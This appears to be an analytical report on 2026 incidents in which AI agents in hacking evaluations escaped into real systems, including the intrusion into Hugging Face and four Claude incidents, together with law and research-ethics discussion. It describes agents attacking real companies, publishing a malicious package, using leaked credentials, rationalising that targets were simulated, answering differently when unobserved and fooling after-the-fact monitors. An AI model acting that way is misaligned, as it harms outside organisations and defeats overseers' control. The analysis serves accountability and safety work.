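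There was also a public precedent in March 2026, when researchers at Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had diverted computer chips during its training, according to *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), a briefing for company boards by the law firm Allens.

Anonymous warnings deserve some caution, because after any accident at a large company, some employees will remember predicting it. The employee's remark also describes a company that was trying to fix each hole. The case against OpenAI's monitoring doesn't depend on these sources, because the company itself acknowledges what its staff saw in May and June.

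### What Hugging Face paid for not knowing

Until 20 July, Hugging Face did not know who had broken in. It could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not which model the agents used or what their operator wanted. The operator could have been a criminal group about to sell its data, or a government planning to tamper with models that other people download. Hugging Face therefore began replacing more credentials than those it knew the intruder had taken, and advised its users to replace theirs.

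Staff also rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training institute, explains that the staff couldn't tell scattered pieces of benchmark code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Someone who knew about ExploitGym could have helped them identify much of the benchmark code.

Hugging Face tried to sort through its logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because a log of an attack looks much like an attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines instead.

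Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who reconstructed the attack, later said that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates a change without making it. During the attack, though, Hugging Face couldn't assume that an unknown intruder would stay that careful.

Some of this work was unavoidable, because a company has to replace stolen passwords even if the intruder meant no harm. But OpenAI had records of what its agents had taken and why. If it had been reading them, it could have phoned Hugging Face on 13 July and spared the company much of the guesswork.

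### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs. That day Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking evaluations before it knew whether anyone had been harmed.

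By Friday it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. On Monday 27 July it notified the organisations, along with Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. It published its account on 30 July, while still trying to reach one of the three.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known intrusion in the incidents first announced | 9 July | April |
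| First sign that staff noticed | late May | 23 July |
| Company connects its models to a victim | 20 July | 24 July |
| Company tells the victim | 20 July | 27 July |
| Company tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Anthropic took a week from first suspicion to publication, which compares well with OpenAI's two months. One minor criticism is that it let a weekend pass between identifying the victims and telling them, though the models had obtained working credentials in at least two of the cases. The delay before that was longer, since the first of these incidents happened in April and at least one victim had gone about three months without hearing of it.

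The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but a laboratory can't count on victims to do so. If a victim doesn't know about an experiment and sees no sign of a break-in, only the people running the experiment can warn it.

Anthropic later calculated that each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a person who checked the logs a few times a day could have intervened. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

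Reading transcripts afterwards is also weak because reviewers have to know which ones to read. Anthropic's first search used AI agents to find the relevant runs and missed a set that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

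Automatic monitoring also has limits. When Anthropic tried new monitors that reviewed a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the worst of the incidents because they treated as true the model's written claim that it was in a simulation. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did catch the behaviour. A laboratory probably needs some alarms that don't rely on a model's explanations, such as one that goes off whenever a supposedly sealed test contacts the internet.

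Anthropic also had to correct its July account. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by its models, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. It now says that it gave too much weight to what Claude wrote, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In its first notice, OpenAI likewise misjudged what most of its agents were trying to do.

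These errors are a reason to keep early notices short, but not to delay them. Victims first need to know when the intruder came and what it reached. An explanation of why the model acted as it did can wait for the full report. Publishing quickly also helped people OpenAI had never heard of, because Anthropic might not have looked without OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

### When to stop a test

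A good rule for tests like these would be to pause after an alert unless somebody can show that the activity is within the test's limits. Stopping only when an alert is unexplained isn't enough, because responders may have an explanation that is more serious than the alert itself, as they did on 27 June in OpenAI's own timeline.

The rule should also cover restarts, such as the one on 7 July. Closing the hole an intruder used is not enough if the intruder will return with the same goal.

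The on-call staff have a reasonable defence. Hacking evaluations produce behaviour that looks like hacking, so they often set off tools built to catch hackers. A team that halts a test at every alarm will finish few tests and soon start ignoring the alarms. Hugging Face had a related difficulty as the target. Lee writes that the agents' early probes were individually too minor to trigger an escalation.

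Whether an alarm is a good reason to stop a test depends largely on where it is placed. A port sweep among an exercise's own target machines is normal and needs no urgent response, but the sweep on 27 June took place in OpenAI's wider research environment. An alarm at the boundary between the target machines and that environment should not go off during a well-run test, so there is good reason to stop whenever it does.

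False alarms still cost money. If a pause costs *C*, an incident would do harm *H*, and the chance that an alert is real is *p*, pausing is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose one alert in 50 is real and each pause wastes $20,000 of computing and staff time. The laboratory then spends $1 million on pauses for every real incident it catches, which is worthwhile only if an incident would do more than $1 million of harm. These figures are invented, and *p* in particular is hard to estimate for a new model.

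The laboratory bears all the losses from pausing a test, while much of the harm from continuing falls on outsiders. A research team that weighs only its own losses will therefore stop too rarely, even if everyone on it is conscientious. In most risky activities the neighbours can at least complain, but outsiders can't see an AI evaluation and usually don't know that it is happening.

Pausing a run can also be less disruptive than researchers fear. In his talk on 1 July, OpenAI's Abhishek Bhardwaj described long-running agents that engineers can save partway through and restore later. Where that works, a false alarm delays the run but doesn't end it. Researchers can report paused runs as a separate category, which deals with much of the worry about missing data. Pausing won't work perfectly for every test, because an agent attacking a live target machine may have lost its connections by the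 time it resumes.

The decision to halt an expensive evaluation may fall to a junior engineer on a Saturday, who will have to justify it on Monday. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), summarizes it as calling for each agent to have a named human owner and for authority to shut agents down to be settled in advance. OpenAI has since taken a similar approach, telling responders to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

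Carrying on in June saved OpenAI little research time. After the incident it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

### Blameless postmortems

Anthropic says its approach to the fixes is "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". A blameless postmortem is a written review of what made a mistake easy to make, without punishment for the person who made it. Software companies borrowed the idea from aviation and medicine. People who fear for their jobs hide their errors, and firing one engineer doesn't stop the next from making the same mistake. OpenAI's technical report follows a similar pattern, with dates and job roles but no staff names, and many pages on what the company will change.

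This seems the right way to treat the on-call staff of 27 June, because they had no clear rules about when to halt a run and OpenAI will depend on people like them to speak up next time.

The method is less satisfying for Hugging Face. It suits internal faults, where the organisation that made the mistake also suffers most of the loss and can decide that learning from it is enough. Hugging Face had no part in the experiment and had not agreed to any risk. An outsider who has been harmed can reasonably ask who is responsible and what they will do to put it right, and a list of lessons learned doesn't answer either question.

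According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and requested $100 million worth of computing to build defences and the release of the attack's details for others to study. By then, OpenAI had given Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. OpenAI published its 37-page report a month later.

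The objection holds against a company that uses blamelessness to avoid what it owes the people it harmed, but a company can decline to punish an engineer and still accept responsibility itself by notifying victims, giving them its records and paying for repairs. Anthropic seems to lean toward this approach, since it says it will approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, even though an outside partner built the test environments.

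OpenAI's report also falls short by the standards of a blameless postmortem, which should explain why a bad decision looked sensible to the people who made it. The report spends pages on why the agents acted as they did, but covers the decision of 27 June in a single sentence and gives no reasons for it. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report also omits the instructions researchers gave the agents.

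OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs. It conceded in the technical report that some of these "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in the blog post it published the same day.

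## Authorization: who may permit an intrusion, and what counts as permission

Stopping a test quickly limits the damage, but the tester has still entered somebody else's computer without permission. Authorization means consent from a person entitled to control access to a system, usually its owner. Similarly, under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorized if the person gaining it has no right to control access and lacks the consent of anyone who does.

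An intrusion requires consent even when the intruder means well, partly because anyone can claim to mean well. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by lawyers at the London firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that a criminal could pose as someone protecting systems from attack. Consent is also required when a system is easy to enter, since a missing password suggests only that the owner was careless. An employer can tell its staff to attack a system, but unless it controls that system, its approval protects them only from discipline at work.

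Consent also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test courthouse security. A county sheriff arrested two of the testers inside a courthouse at night. They had a letter from the state, but the sheriff said the building belonged to the county and the state couldn't authorize a break-in there. The testers spent a night in jail on burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced and then dropped in early 2020.

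### What a penetration-test contract contains

A penetration-test contract puts the owner's consent in writing. It lists the targets, usually by network address or domain name, and any exclusions, such as a hospital's patient monitors or a supplier's server. It also specifies which methods the testers may use. An owner might allow them to guess passwords but forbid anything that could crash a machine.

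The contract sets start and end dates, which help the client tell the test from a real attack. It also lists a phone number for each side that somebody will answer at any hour. Testers call the client's number if they break something, find signs of an earlier intruder or aren't sure a machine belongs to the client.

Careful testers check the target list before they start, because clients make mistakes about what they own and one wrong digit in an address can point to a stranger's machine. If they find an unlisted machine during the test, they leave it alone. They can ask the client to add it, but the client can agree only if it owns the machine.

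### Four intrusions from Irregular's test ranges

Claude models broke into real organisations from practice networks, or ranges, that Irregular had built. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July 2026 involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the ranges had a live connection. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) repeats Anthropic's explanation that the company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to defeat any barrier to get out.

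In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to name a user of a chat application run by a fictional company, whose name was almost the same as that of a real company with a working website. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, Claude spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success, then found the real company and attacked it instead. It downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. Claude described the 433 people listed there as real users, but continued because it thought the real company was part of the exercise.

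Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection of Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. It needed an email address to open an account, and its efforts to get one included looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and Claude used them to enter that company's live database.

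Early in the run, Claude wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, one reason was that the date on the machines was in 2026.

The range automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet and tested whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then scanned about 9,000 targets, mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into a company's systems. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared that company out of scope and stopped.

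In July Anthropic presented this stop as cautiously encouraging, but its later experiments make the stop look lucky. When researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

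In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that was already in use. It tried to give up because the exercise had become impossible, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times. Later it found a stranger's machine, used a password stored in a file to become administrator and read one person's personal information.

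These descriptions come from Anthropic. Irregular worked with it on the July review and began an investigation of its own, and might describe the misunderstanding differently. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. (In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company distinguishes the first three from a British government test that gave Claude internet access on purpose.)

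### The evaluation prompt beside a test contract

The left column below shows an invented but typical scope that a client might give human testers hired for the same exercises. The right column shows what Anthropic has said about its prompts and test setup.

| Human testers' scope | Claude's instructions |
|---|---|
| Attack only these listed machines | A target machine, with no statement that other machines were out of scope |
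| Leave these systems alone | No limits on where to look for the flag |
| Use these methods and no others | No particular method |
| Work between these dates | No dates mentioned; some sessions ended when time or computing budget ran out |
| Call this number if anything looks wrong | No contact mentioned; in the fourth incident, a command for giving up that failed |
| The client confirms that it owns these systems | A statement that everything was simulated and there was no internet access |

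The statement in the last row probably caused the most harm. An ML researcher would naturally write "you have no internet access" to describe the experiment, but a security engineer would want someone to check it, because it is also the only boundary. If the prompt had said "do not use the internet", the rule would still have applied after somebody left a connection open. Instead, the statement became false and gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as fake.

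Somebody could also have checked the fictional company's name. The organisations that run the internet's naming system have reserved endings such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register. If a tester thinks such a name would reveal the exercise to the model and change how it behaves, the tester can register a realistic name and point it at the practice network.

In July Anthropic thought that a clear list of systems in and out of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its experiments with Opus 4.7 give some support to this. When researchers replayed parts of the original run, Claude acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record that the business had existed for years lowered the figure only to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than tampering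 or scanning. A firm note from the operator prohibiting access brought it to zero.

Mythos 5 was harder to restrain. A reminder that only the named machines were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. Those replays began after Claude had already started to go wrong, so a limit in the original prompt might have worked better. But Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside a stated scope, and in these Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far simulated results apply to the real internet, but these results suggest that its July view was too optimistic for Mythos 5.

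Giving the model a working way to quit might do more. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Starting from when it discovered that its target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. Of everything in the experiments, this option is the closest to giving a human tester a phone number to call, and it is easy to provide. It would probably also have helped Opus 4.6, which had tried to stop eight times.

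### What American law means by intent

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Under the CFAA, intentionally accessing a computer without authorization is a crime if the person obtains information or recklessly causes damage as a result.

Robert Morris, appealing his conviction over the 1988 worm, argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause harm as well as to get in. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruled that the word "intentionally" applied only to the access. It reasoned in part that Congress had dropped a second mention of the required state of mind when it revised the law.

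Morris also argued that he had permission to use some of the computers on the network and had merely exceeded it. The court replied that the worm exploited holes in programs for sending mail and looking up users. Because he had not used those programs for anything related to their intended function, a jury could find that he lacked authorization.

The Morris precedent weakens an AI company's defense that it never expected so much damage, since Morris could say the same and was still convicted. But Morris meant to enter other people's computers, and the precedent is much less help in showing that the company did.

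The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money, which was an improper purpose. The court ruled six to three that he had not "exceeded authorized access", because liability depends on whether a person may enter a given part of a computer, whatever the purpose. It compared this test to a gate that is either up or down.

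If a bad purpose doesn't make permitted access unauthorized, a good purpose presumably doesn't authorize forbidden access, so measuring a model's abilities would not excuse using someone's leaked password. Cases with no technical barrier are harder. Some of Claude's routes into real systems required no login, and the court left open whether a written policy alone can make such access unauthorized. The security community's norm is to ask the owner first, which may be stricter than what the law turns out to require.

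In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr, consider whether a company could break the CFAA through its agents. They note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. They think a prosecutor could plausibly call it reckless to give a powerful hacking model a hacking task, switch off its safeguards and leave it some outside connection.

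This argument has a gap, because the provision Cohen and colleagues rely on requires a prosecutor to show that somebody *intentionally* accessed the computer as well as recklessly causing damage. A company that carelessly lets its agent escape hasn't obviously done that. They cite Morris and a 2021 case in which a judge let a claim against the carmaker Porsche proceed after a remote update caused unintended damage to a vehicle's system. But Porsche had chosen to send the update to its customers' cars, while nobody at OpenAI chose to send agents to Hugging Face.

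A prosecutor might have a stronger case with evidence that staff knew agents were already outside and let them continue, because at some point continuing to run a program that is breaking into other people's computers starts to look intentional. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June, but the public record doesn't show that anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

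Victims can also sue under the CFAA, generally if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. The same part of the law bars claims for negligent software design, and an AI company would surely cite that in its defence. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. The order doesn't settle whether an accidental intrusion is illegal.

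### The British gap and California's lawsuit

British law is even harder to apply to an accidental intrusion. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorized. Mishcon de Reya doubts that OpenAI's conduct would meet that test. The Act also makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer, but this still depends on the person knowing that what they did was unauthorized. The firm sees a possible gap in the law, and asks whether it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can do serious harm online.

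The argument for filling the gap with a new offence is that victims can't protect themselves from experiments they don't know about. But a badly drafted offence could apply to a student whose harmless program malfunctions. Parliament could limit the offence to people who knowingly test powerful hacking systems without reasonable containment, though courts would then have to decide what containment is reasonable.

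On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under two state laws that don't depend on proving an intentional intrusion. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a community shares. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled such tests.

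According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total may include incidents that were not intrusions, since an agent can escape its operator's control without entering anyone else's system. But the state also alleges attacks on third parties, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) also reports the state's claim that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had announced a subpoena to the company in August.

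OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes Pusateri on the reports and new safeguards OpenAI has produced since July. Anthropic's findings support his point about other laboratories. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, cites METR's testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch test models, or on prompts to restrain them. But a common practice can still be unreasonable, and equal carelessness at every other laboratory would not have reduced the harm to Hugging Face.

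The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misled customers instead. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it asks the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. Those orders might affect future tests more than any fine.

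These are still allegations. OpenAI can argue that the attack looks more foreseeable in hindsight than it did in June, and that the term "public nuisance" gives a laboratory very little guidance on what it may do. Security engineers could sympathise with the complaint about vagueness, because they deal with the same problem by writing down the scope in advance.

### When a sincere mistake excuses an intrusion

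An honest mistake reduces a human tester's blame but doesn't make the access authorized. A tester who mistypes an address and scans a stranger's server has still scanned it without authorization. Colleagues will probably forgive the mistake if the tester checked the target list, stopped as soon as something looked wrong and told the server's owner. They would be less forgiving if the tester ignored another company's logo on the server's first page.

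Criminal law gives honest mistakes more weight, especially in Britain, where a person who truly thinks the owner has agreed doesn't know that the access is unauthorized. If Claude were a person, its defence would cite the prompt, in which the organisers had said everything was simulated, and the fact that hacking exercises often include realistic fictional companies. In July, Anthropic called Claude's assumption arguably reasonable.

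It is hard to show that the belief was sincere. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions, one at a time, and asked whether each pointed to a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged that 79% of them pointed to a real system. During the original run, Claude had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. Part of the difference may be because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original was busy with a task. Even so, Claude had the evidence it needed and mostly explained it away.

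Some evidence also suggests that its answers depended on who would read them. When asked partway through whether it might be causing real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note. This doesn't prove that Claude was lying, and Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Still, the difference is a reason not to excuse what Claude did on the grounds that it believed it was in a simulation.

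Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which a security engineer would find more familiar. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorization. When researchers then asked who had granted that authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no permission. Unprompted, it raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays, and a human tester who guessed wrong without asking who owned the system would get little sympathy.

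### Whose belief counts

Authorization depends on whether the owner agreed. The real company had never heard of the exercise, so the access was unauthorized whatever Claude, Anthropic or Irregular believed. Their beliefs matter when deciding whom to blame and how severely.

A court can't convict Claude, because the law doesn't recognise a model as a person, so it would have to look at the people who set up the test. Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until its July review. If that is right, their staff didn't intend to enter anyone's system, although they could still have been careless. Checking a connection before a test is routine, and Anthropic accepts that both companies could have done it.

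Large companies make the question harder because knowledge is scattered among their staff, as it was at OpenAI when the hacking tests resumed in July. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge into an *intention* that no single employee had. Under these approaches, OpenAI knew a good deal before 9 July but still didn't mean to break into Hugging Face.

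Adding up what a company's employees knew seems fair when the charge is recklessness. The company decides how its teams pass on warnings, so it shouldn't escape blame because they were passed on badly. The approach would be unfair if prosecutors used it against individual engineers, who can act only on what they have heard.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, including the risks considered, the containment relied on and the person who approved it. They offer this as a defence against a charge of recklessness. The record would also be evidence against the company if it showed that somebody had raised a concern and been overruled. Keeping one is still good practice, because it makes a named person responsible for judging that the test is sealed.

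What a company can reasonably believe also changes over time. Lowenstein Sandler, another US law firm, observes that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". A laboratory that left a range connected in December 2026 would have to explain why it hadn't checked, because it could no longer say, as it could have in April, that nobody had seen such a thing happen.

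### How a human tester would have fared

Mishcon de Reya thinks that if a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, it would probably fall within what the CFAA ordinarily prohibits. A person who did what Opus 4.7 did would be in serious trouble too. A contractor might fail at an exercise, find a live company with a similar name, download its users' details, recognise them as real people and delete an account. If the contractor said that the names matched and the site was reachable from the exercise, the employer would probably still fire them, and a prosecutor might well not believe them.

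Anthropic itself compares Mythos 5 with a human participant, who it thinks would probably have realized from the effort needed to publish the package that this was no longer just an evaluation. Few people who were looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number would still think they were in a classroom exercise.

Some differences between Claude and a human contractor count in Claude's favour. A contractor knows what year it is, can call the client and can leave. Claude knew about its situation only from the prompt, which was wrong, and from what it found on the network. Opus 4.6 asked to stop eight times. If an employer had given a human tester false instructions and no way to leave or call the client, most people would put much of the blame on the employer.

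The employer would usually be liable as well, because civil courts generally hold employers responsible for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, often even if the employer had forbidden what they did. Nobody yet knows whether courts will treat AI agents the same way. If they don't, companies would have a perverse incentive to replace human testers with agents that are harder to supervise, because doing so could reduce their liability.

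Making laboratories liable for everything a model does wouldn't forbid them from testing it, but they can reasonably object that it would discourage tests that reveal dangerous abilities before release. A company that doesn't test will learn about those abilities from its customers. Penetration-testing firms face a similar risk whenever they work on a client's network, and they manage it with insurance, written permission and checks of the target's address before they start.

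## Experiments on systems and people outside the laboratory

A penetration tester can get a client's permission in a signed contract, but some researchers can't get permission in advance from everyone their experiments affect. A researcher who wants to know how many of the world's web servers share a flaw can't ask every owner, and one who wants to know whether people fall for a trick would spoil the result by warning them. Researchers in both situations sometimes use live testing, which means deliberately experimenting on a live system (one in real use by people who are not part of the experiment) or on the people themselves.

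A live test differs from an accidental escape because somebody chooses to involve outsiders, and could first ask them, or at least ask colleagues whether to go ahead. In the accidental escapes, nobody at OpenAI chose to involve Hugging Face, and nobody chose the companies that Claude attacked from misconfigured hacking exercises. Some recent AI cases are hard to classify, because the laboratory deliberately gave the model internet access but didn't expect what the model would do with it.

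### Consent when nobody can ask everyone

Security researchers' usual ethical guide is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security first circulated in 2011. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to research on people that followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The Menlo Report has four principles:

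- Respect for persons: get informed consent, and take extra care with vulnerable people.
- Beneficence: weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit, and reduce the harm, for instance by keeping data confidential.
- Justice: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: obey the law, be open about methods and answer for the results.

Medical ethics focuses on the patient in the study. Computing research can also harm people who never took part, and it can reach millions of them within hours, so computer scientists wanted their own ethical guidelines, which became the Menlo Report. The US Department of Homeland Security, which published the report, has since archived it without replacing it, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*.

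Internet-wide scanning shows how the field applies these principles when consent is impossible. A scan sends a short message to every public address and records which machines respond. In 2013 Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that could scan nearly all of the roughly four billion addresses then in common use in under 45 minutes.

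Much of the published advice on how to scan the internet considerately became custom. Researchers scan no more often than the question requires, and slowly enough not to overload anyone. They put up a web page at the address they scan from, saying who they are and what the study is for, and they stop scanning any network whose owner objects. They don't guess passwords or use flaws the scan finds, because either would be an intrusion.

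Owners who opted out of the Michigan scans in the first year held about 0.1% of public addresses. This suggests few owners minded, though most probably never noticed. Scans do harm some equipment. One researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues had changed a study because even standard scans might crash machines on old networks. Another consulted network operators, lawyers and senior colleagues before starting a large scan.

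An anonymous researcher ignored these customs in 2012 by logging into about 420,000 badly protected devices and using them to scan the internet. The resulting map was unusually detailed, and academics argued about whether it was right even to use the data.

### How often security papers discuss ethics

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also studied how security researchers behave in practice. They read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers for an average of 48 minutes each. Three people classified the papers. All three read the first 30, and they compared notes regularly up to the 460th. After that, each worked alone, and the lead author checked a random tenth for consistency.

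They found no discussion of ethics in 839 of the papers, or 73%. That sounds worse than it is, because most of those papers offered proofs, better designs or ways of finding bugs, and involved no human subjects and no particular flaw in anybody's product. The other 315 papers concentrated on a few topics:

| Topic | Papers mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Telling the people affected about a flaw | 257 |
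| Weighing or reducing risks | 159 |
| Confidentiality | 110 |
| Informed consent | 89 |
| Paying participants | 79 |
| Obeying the law | 56 |
| The Menlo Report by name | 36 |
| Fairness | 18 |

Papers that studied people discussed ethics much more often than the rest. Of 116 such papers, 102 did so, and most mentioned approval from a review board, the university committee that checks research on human subjects. Security researchers who experiment on machines often have no equivalent review. Their boards may decline to look at the project or lack the expertise to judge it.

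The interviews suggest that researchers think about ethics more than they write about it. Several had dropped ideas because they couldn't find an acceptable method. One, for example, wanted to replicate sophisticated attacks but couldn't see how to do that on a university network. Most relied on instinct and on what their supervisors had taught them. They had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they are probably more scrupulous than average. One interviewee thought academics were "overly cautious" and industry "dramatically under-cautious", and companies now run most of the riskiest AI experiments.

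### Deceiving people to see how they react

Security's best-known scandal over consent began at the University of Minnesota. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether somebody could sneak flaws into Linux, the operating system core that runs most of the world's servers. Programmers send patches (proposed changes) to the Linux maintainers, who decide what to include. Wu and Lu sent a handful of patches under false names. The patches appeared to fix small bugs but were meant to create the conditions for a vulnerability, so the researchers called them "hypocrite commits". They said they told the maintainers about the problem before any of the code went into Linux.

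Their defence was serious. Criminals and governments can attack open-source software in the same way, and Wu and Lu said they couldn't ask permission because a maintainer who expects a trick will look harder than usual. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, Wu and Lu contacted their university's review board only after advice they received during peer review, and the board decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's top conferences, accepted the paper.

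In April 2021 another member of Lu's group sent patches that the maintainers considered useless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were part of the same research, banned contributions from the whole university and began removing its earlier ones. The researchers replied that the new patches were unrelated to the experiment. By then maintainers were rechecking more than 400 old contributions from Minnesota, most of which turned out to be fine. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper that month.

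The ban was crude because it also hit people who had done nothing wrong. But the maintainers had just learned that people with university addresses might not be acting in good faith, and they had no quick way to tell who else was testing them. Wu and Lu had counted the few minutes maintainers would spend reviewing the patches, but not the loss of trust, which took up far more time. The experiment also showed little. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every faulty patch, and a handful of attempts was too few to show how often reviewers miss them.

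The researchers could have asked one or two of the project's leaders for approval without telling the reviewers. Companies do this when they send their own staff fake phishing emails. A leader can't fully consent on behalf of volunteers, who have no employment contract, but somebody inside the project would have known about the experiment and could have stopped the bad code.

Four years later, AI researchers at the University of Zurich made a similar choice on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they posted more than a thousand comments written by language models, using accounts that posed as people. One account claimed to be a rape survivor and another a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier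 posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only when it was over, and told the members in April 2025.

The researchers reported in draft results that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. If that is right, the finding is important, because people running propaganda campaigns wouldn't ask for consent either. The researchers argued that asking would have ruined the test, and said they had read each comment before posting it.

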